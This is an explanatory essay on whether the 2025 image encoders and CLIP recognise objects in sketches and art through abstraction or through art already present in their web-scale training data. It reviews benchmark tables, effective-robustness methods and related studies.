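An image encoder is a network, such as CLIP's image network, whose output other programs can use. Three were released in 2025. Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder learn from images with captions, much as CLIP does. Meta's DINOv3 learns from images alone, mainly by being trained to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

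Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, compared all three using linear probes. They froze each encoder, fitted a simple classifier to its output on ImageNet's labelled images, and tested the classifier on other test sets. The table gives percent accuracy, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives an error score, so lower is better.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (errors) |
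|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 (its predecessor) | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |

Siméoni and colleagues present these results as domain generalisation from ImageNet. That is accurate for the classifier, which trained almost entirely on photographs, but the results depend mostly on the encoder, which had already learned from web images.

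DINOv3 was trained without captions or labels identifying a drawn dog and a photographed dog as the same thing, yet a classifier fitted to its features for photographs labels 91% of the renditions correctly. CLIP can learn the connection from captions that use the word "dog" for both. DINOv3's encoder must instead place many drawings near photographs of the same objects because of something in the pictures themselves. This is some evidence for abstraction, although the network may have needed a lot of art in its training data to learn what drawings and photographs have in common.

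*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports "86.6 average zero-shot ImageNet robustness". The average covers six test sets. Four contain photographs (ImageNet's ordinary validation set, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A) and only two contain renditions, so a model could raise the average a good deal without getting better at art.

Bolya and colleagues' experiments with the training method show that results depend on more than the data. They kept the 2.3 billion image-text pairs fixed and changed other things, such as the batch size, the optimiser and the image resolution. Five of these changes together added 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.0 points on the six-set average. They conclude that accuracy on ImageNet improves more with data, while robustness can improve with better training techniques. This does not necessarily conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that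 the training data determine robustness. A better model usually gains more on hard tests than on easy ones, so part of the improvement may be the ordinary kind that effective robustness subtracts. Bolya and colleagues' new method also scaled distinctly better than the old one on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain no art.

### What the developers disclose about art

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP 2 on WebLI, a set of 10 billion images with 12 billion captions in 109 languages. They drew 90% of the image-text pairs from English-language web pages and filtered the data to reduce biases relating to sensitive attributes. Their description of the data does not mention art. Their main results table also omits ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so SigLIP 2's scores on renditions in the table above come from a competitor's measurements.

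Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and built the training data in three parts. For the largest part, they sorted the images into groups by similarity, then into groups of groups, and sampled evenly across them. They say the resulting 1.689 billion images have "balanced coverage of all visual concepts appearing on the web". For the second part, they searched the pool for images similar to those in chosen reference datasets. The third part is public datasets, including ImageNet.

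They give no figure for the share of art, and the sampling procedure makes it hard to guess. Sampling evenly across groups could make drawings much more common than they are on Instagram if drawings form their own groups, but it might not if images are grouped mostly by the object they show.

The choice of training images affected some tests much more than others. In short training runs, a model trained on the mixture scored 87.0% on a test of plant and animal species, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the raw pool. On ObjectNet, the gain was only 2.5 points. One would expect this difference if the extra accuracy came largely from training images that covered the tested material, but the comparison did not include a test of renditions.

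### Why outsiders can't settle the question

If a model correctly identifies a sketch of a teapot, its answer doesn't show whether the training data contained that sketch, other sketches of teapots, sketches of other things, or no sketches. The studies of LAION could tell these cases apart only because the researchers had the training images.

A model's weights are a poor substitute for its training data. Finding a unit that responds to etchings doesn't show how many etchings the model trained on, or whether any of them depicted a teapot. Testing on unusual styles also has limits, because testers have to know which styles are rare in the training data. Li and colleagues could only partly establish that the distortions in LAION-C are rare in LAION, even though LAION is open.

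The developers could answer the question fairly easily. A classifier like the one Mayilvahanan and colleagues built would give a rough count of renditions, although their own estimates for LAION-200M depended heavily on the method. Publishing that count would show whether a test on sketches can be treated as a test on unfamiliar images, though it would not prove either explanation.

### Allowing for different training data

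Effective robustness compares a model with others of the same accuracy on a standard test, usually ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that this is unfair when the models were trained on different data. ImageNet's test photographs resemble the training data of an ImageNet model, but not CLIP's. CLIP's ImageNet score therefore understates how well it does on familiar material, and its scores on other tests look surprisingly high.

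The problem showed up when models trained on ImageNet and CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M were both tested on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models looked more robust when the models were matched by accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when they were matched by accuracy on a test set made from YFCC.

Their solution is to control for both accuracies at once. They predict accuracy on the shifted test as

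β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b),

where x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, y its accuracy on a test set from the other training source, and expit the inverse of the logit. They fit w₁, w₂ and b to a large group of models, so that a plane replaces the usual line. Effective robustness is still the model's actual accuracy on the shifted test minus the predicted accuracy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ImageNet model and a LAION model both score 60% on ImageNet, but 35% and 60% respectively on pictures held out from LAION. The old measure predicts the same accuracy on sketches for both models. The new one can predict a much higher accuracy for the LAION model, and it counts only accuracy above that prediction as robustness.

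LAION has no class labels, so Shi and colleagues made a test set by matching its captions to ImageNet's class names. They then fitted the plane to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pairs, or on mixtures of the two. The plane accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 22% for a single line. When measured against the plane instead of the line, the LAION models' average effective robustness fell from 9.5 points to −0.7 on ImageNet-R and from 8.7 to −1.1 on ImageNet-Sketch.

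These averages partly reflect the fitting, because the LAION models were used to fit the plane. CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION are a better check, since Shi and colleagues left them out of the fit. These models' effective robustness fell from 38.9 points to −1.3 on sketches and from 39.8 to 7.5 on ImageNet-R, so the plane did not remove all of their advantage on ImageNet-R.

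Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers. This result fits both coverage and abstraction. Their measure accounts for a model's score on a test set held out from LAION, which presumably contains drawings, as LAION does. A model could do well on those drawings because it had trained on similar ones or because it had learned depiction-invariant concepts, and its advantage would disappear in either case. Effective robustness therefore no longer supports claims that CLIP is generally robust, but the result does not show how CLIP recognises sketches.

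The method needs a test set that matches each model's training data, so it cannot be used on models whose training data are private, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires the two training sources to be more similar to each other than to the shifted test set. LAION and ImageNet may not meet this condition for sketches, because LAION contains so many renditions. Shi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the usual shifted tests are still unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale data.

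### Estimating how unfamiliar a test is

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* ranks test sets by their distance from ImageNet, scored out of 100. The researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets. Half of each dataset's score comes from its images, using a network calibrated on ImageNet's photographs, and half comes from its class names. For the class names, CLIP chooses among the names from both ImageNet and the new dataset, and the score is the total probability it gives to names found only in the new dataset.

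The higher a dataset's score, the less CLIP gained on it from the fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.76. But the image half of the score alone had a correlation of only −0.10, so the ranking depends heavily on new class names. ImageNet-Sketch scores 42.8 and ImageNet-R 43.9, while a set of flower photographs has the highest score, 90.3, even though the web is full of flower photographs. The score measures distance from ImageNet, which helps predict the effect of fine-tuning on ImageNet but can't show what is unfamiliar to CLIP.

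The same researchers tried to make some styles unfamiliar to CLIP by training it to forget them. They trained it further until a small classifier could no longer distinguish DomainNet's pictures from random noise, using 595,000 captioned web images to help it keep its general abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, on its clip art from 64.3% to 53.0%, and on its doodles from 12.1% to 0.3%. Accuracy on its photographs also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%.

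This takes far less computation than retraining, but it only works as a substitute if the model has really lost what it learned, and one result suggests it hasn't. On the sketches in PACS, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 30.0% after the forgetting. Fine-tuning the model on ImageNet then raised it to 71.1%, close to the 75.9% that the original CLIP scored after the same fine-tuning. ImageNet has very few sketches, so the forgetting had probably hidden most of CLIP's ability without removing it.

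The training data of most vision-language models (models that take both pictures and text) are not public, so nobody can check whether such a model has seen a given kind of object. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore call an image unfamiliar if the object in it probably received little attention in training. This covers objects that are incidental to the scene and objects that appear in an unusual form.

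To find such images, they use models trained with a contrastive objective like CLIP's. In theory, a perfectly trained model of this type gives an image x and a description c a score that rises with

PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))],

which is large when the two occur together more often than chance would produce. An object that is present in the picture but gets a low score, or ranks below other descriptions, becomes a candidate. Lin and colleagues run several models, treat the cases that all of them flag as hard and the cases on which they disagree as simple, and have people check the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and the ten vision-language models they tested did markedly worse on them than on ordinary images, even when the objects were common.

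OODBench relies on contrastive models having the same gaps as the models under test. It also treats a low score as a sign of weak training, though a half-hidden traffic light at the edge of a photograph is hard to recognise however many traffic lights a model has seen. And, as with ImageNet-A, images chosen because some models do badly on them are likely to be hard for related models too. OODBench is a useful warning against assuming that common objects are easy to recognise, but it doesn't isolate artistic style, so it can't show whether models recognise objects in art by abstraction or because their training data contain art.

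### Whether one kind of robustness carries over to another

A model that really can recognise objects in any style might still not be robust in other ways. Taori and colleagues found that most techniques for making ImageNet models robust gave them little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, though not all of those benefited. On one test, a few models trained on altered or deliberately perturbed images also did better than expected, so some robustness carries over.

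The 2025 encoders show a similar mixture. Siméoni and colleagues tested nine encoders under the same conditions, and the three best on ImageNet-R were also the three best on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Those three also led on ImageNet itself, so some of this overlap arises just because better models tend to do better on everything.

A model that recognises objects well in art may not do so in photographs altered by ImageNet-C's blur, noise and other distortions. SigLIP 2 is tied for first on ImageNet-R, 11 points ahead of DINOv2, but it makes more errors than DINOv2 on distorted photographs (30.0 against 24.1). It also nearly matches Perception Encoder on both rendition tests but trails it by more than four points on ImageNet-A. An encoder's score on cartoons would therefore be of little use to someone choosing one for blurry security footage.

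Models that perform almost equally on one art task can differ widely on another. DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder have almost equal scores on ImageNet-R, which tests object recognition in renditions. When Siméoni and colleagues tested how well the same encoders could find the matching artwork in a collection from the Metropolitan Museum, DINOv3 scored 55.4 out of 100 on a precision measure, SigLIP 2 scored 13.9 and Perception Encoder scored 10.6. Matching a particular vase requires details that a model can ignore when naming "a vase", so the low scores are not failures of object recognition. But they do show that a model's score on renditions is weak evidence of its ability with art in general.

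The CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural were robust to unusual photographs but not to renditions. Developers who claim general robustness therefore have to test each kind of distribution shift separately.

### Whether wide coverage is enough

One reply is that the distinction doesn't matter in practice if the training set contains nearly everything people will show the model. Radford and colleagues hoped for something like this when they trained CLIP, and training sets have since grown from 400 million images to billions. A thousand objects in 500 styles make only 500,000 combinations, so 10 billion images would be enough for 20,000 of each.

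For many uses, this seems right. Most pictures that people upload to a photo search engine or a chatbot resemble pictures already on the web, and a model trained on millions of cartoons will handle a user's cartoon well. A developer who discovers a gap can often fill it with further training, as Li and colleagues did for their six distortions.

Web images are spread unevenly over combinations of object and style, with a huge number of cartoon dogs and very few etchings of radiators. Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy on a concept rises only with the logarithm of its number of examples, and collecting more web images mostly adds to combinations that are already common. Rare combinations may also suffer from the shortcut that Kempf and colleagues found, in which training on sketches of some objects made a model worse at recognising sketches of others.

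New styles are a harder problem, because no training set can include a style that appears after its developers collected the data. They can add examples later, but only once they know about the style and have enough pictures of it. This delay is a minor inconvenience for a photo search engine, but it is more serious for a system that has to act immediately on what it sees. Lin and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of where unfamiliar images become a safety risk. Developers of such systems need to know how the model behaves on a new style before any examples exist, and accuracy on well-covered styles doesn't provide that information.
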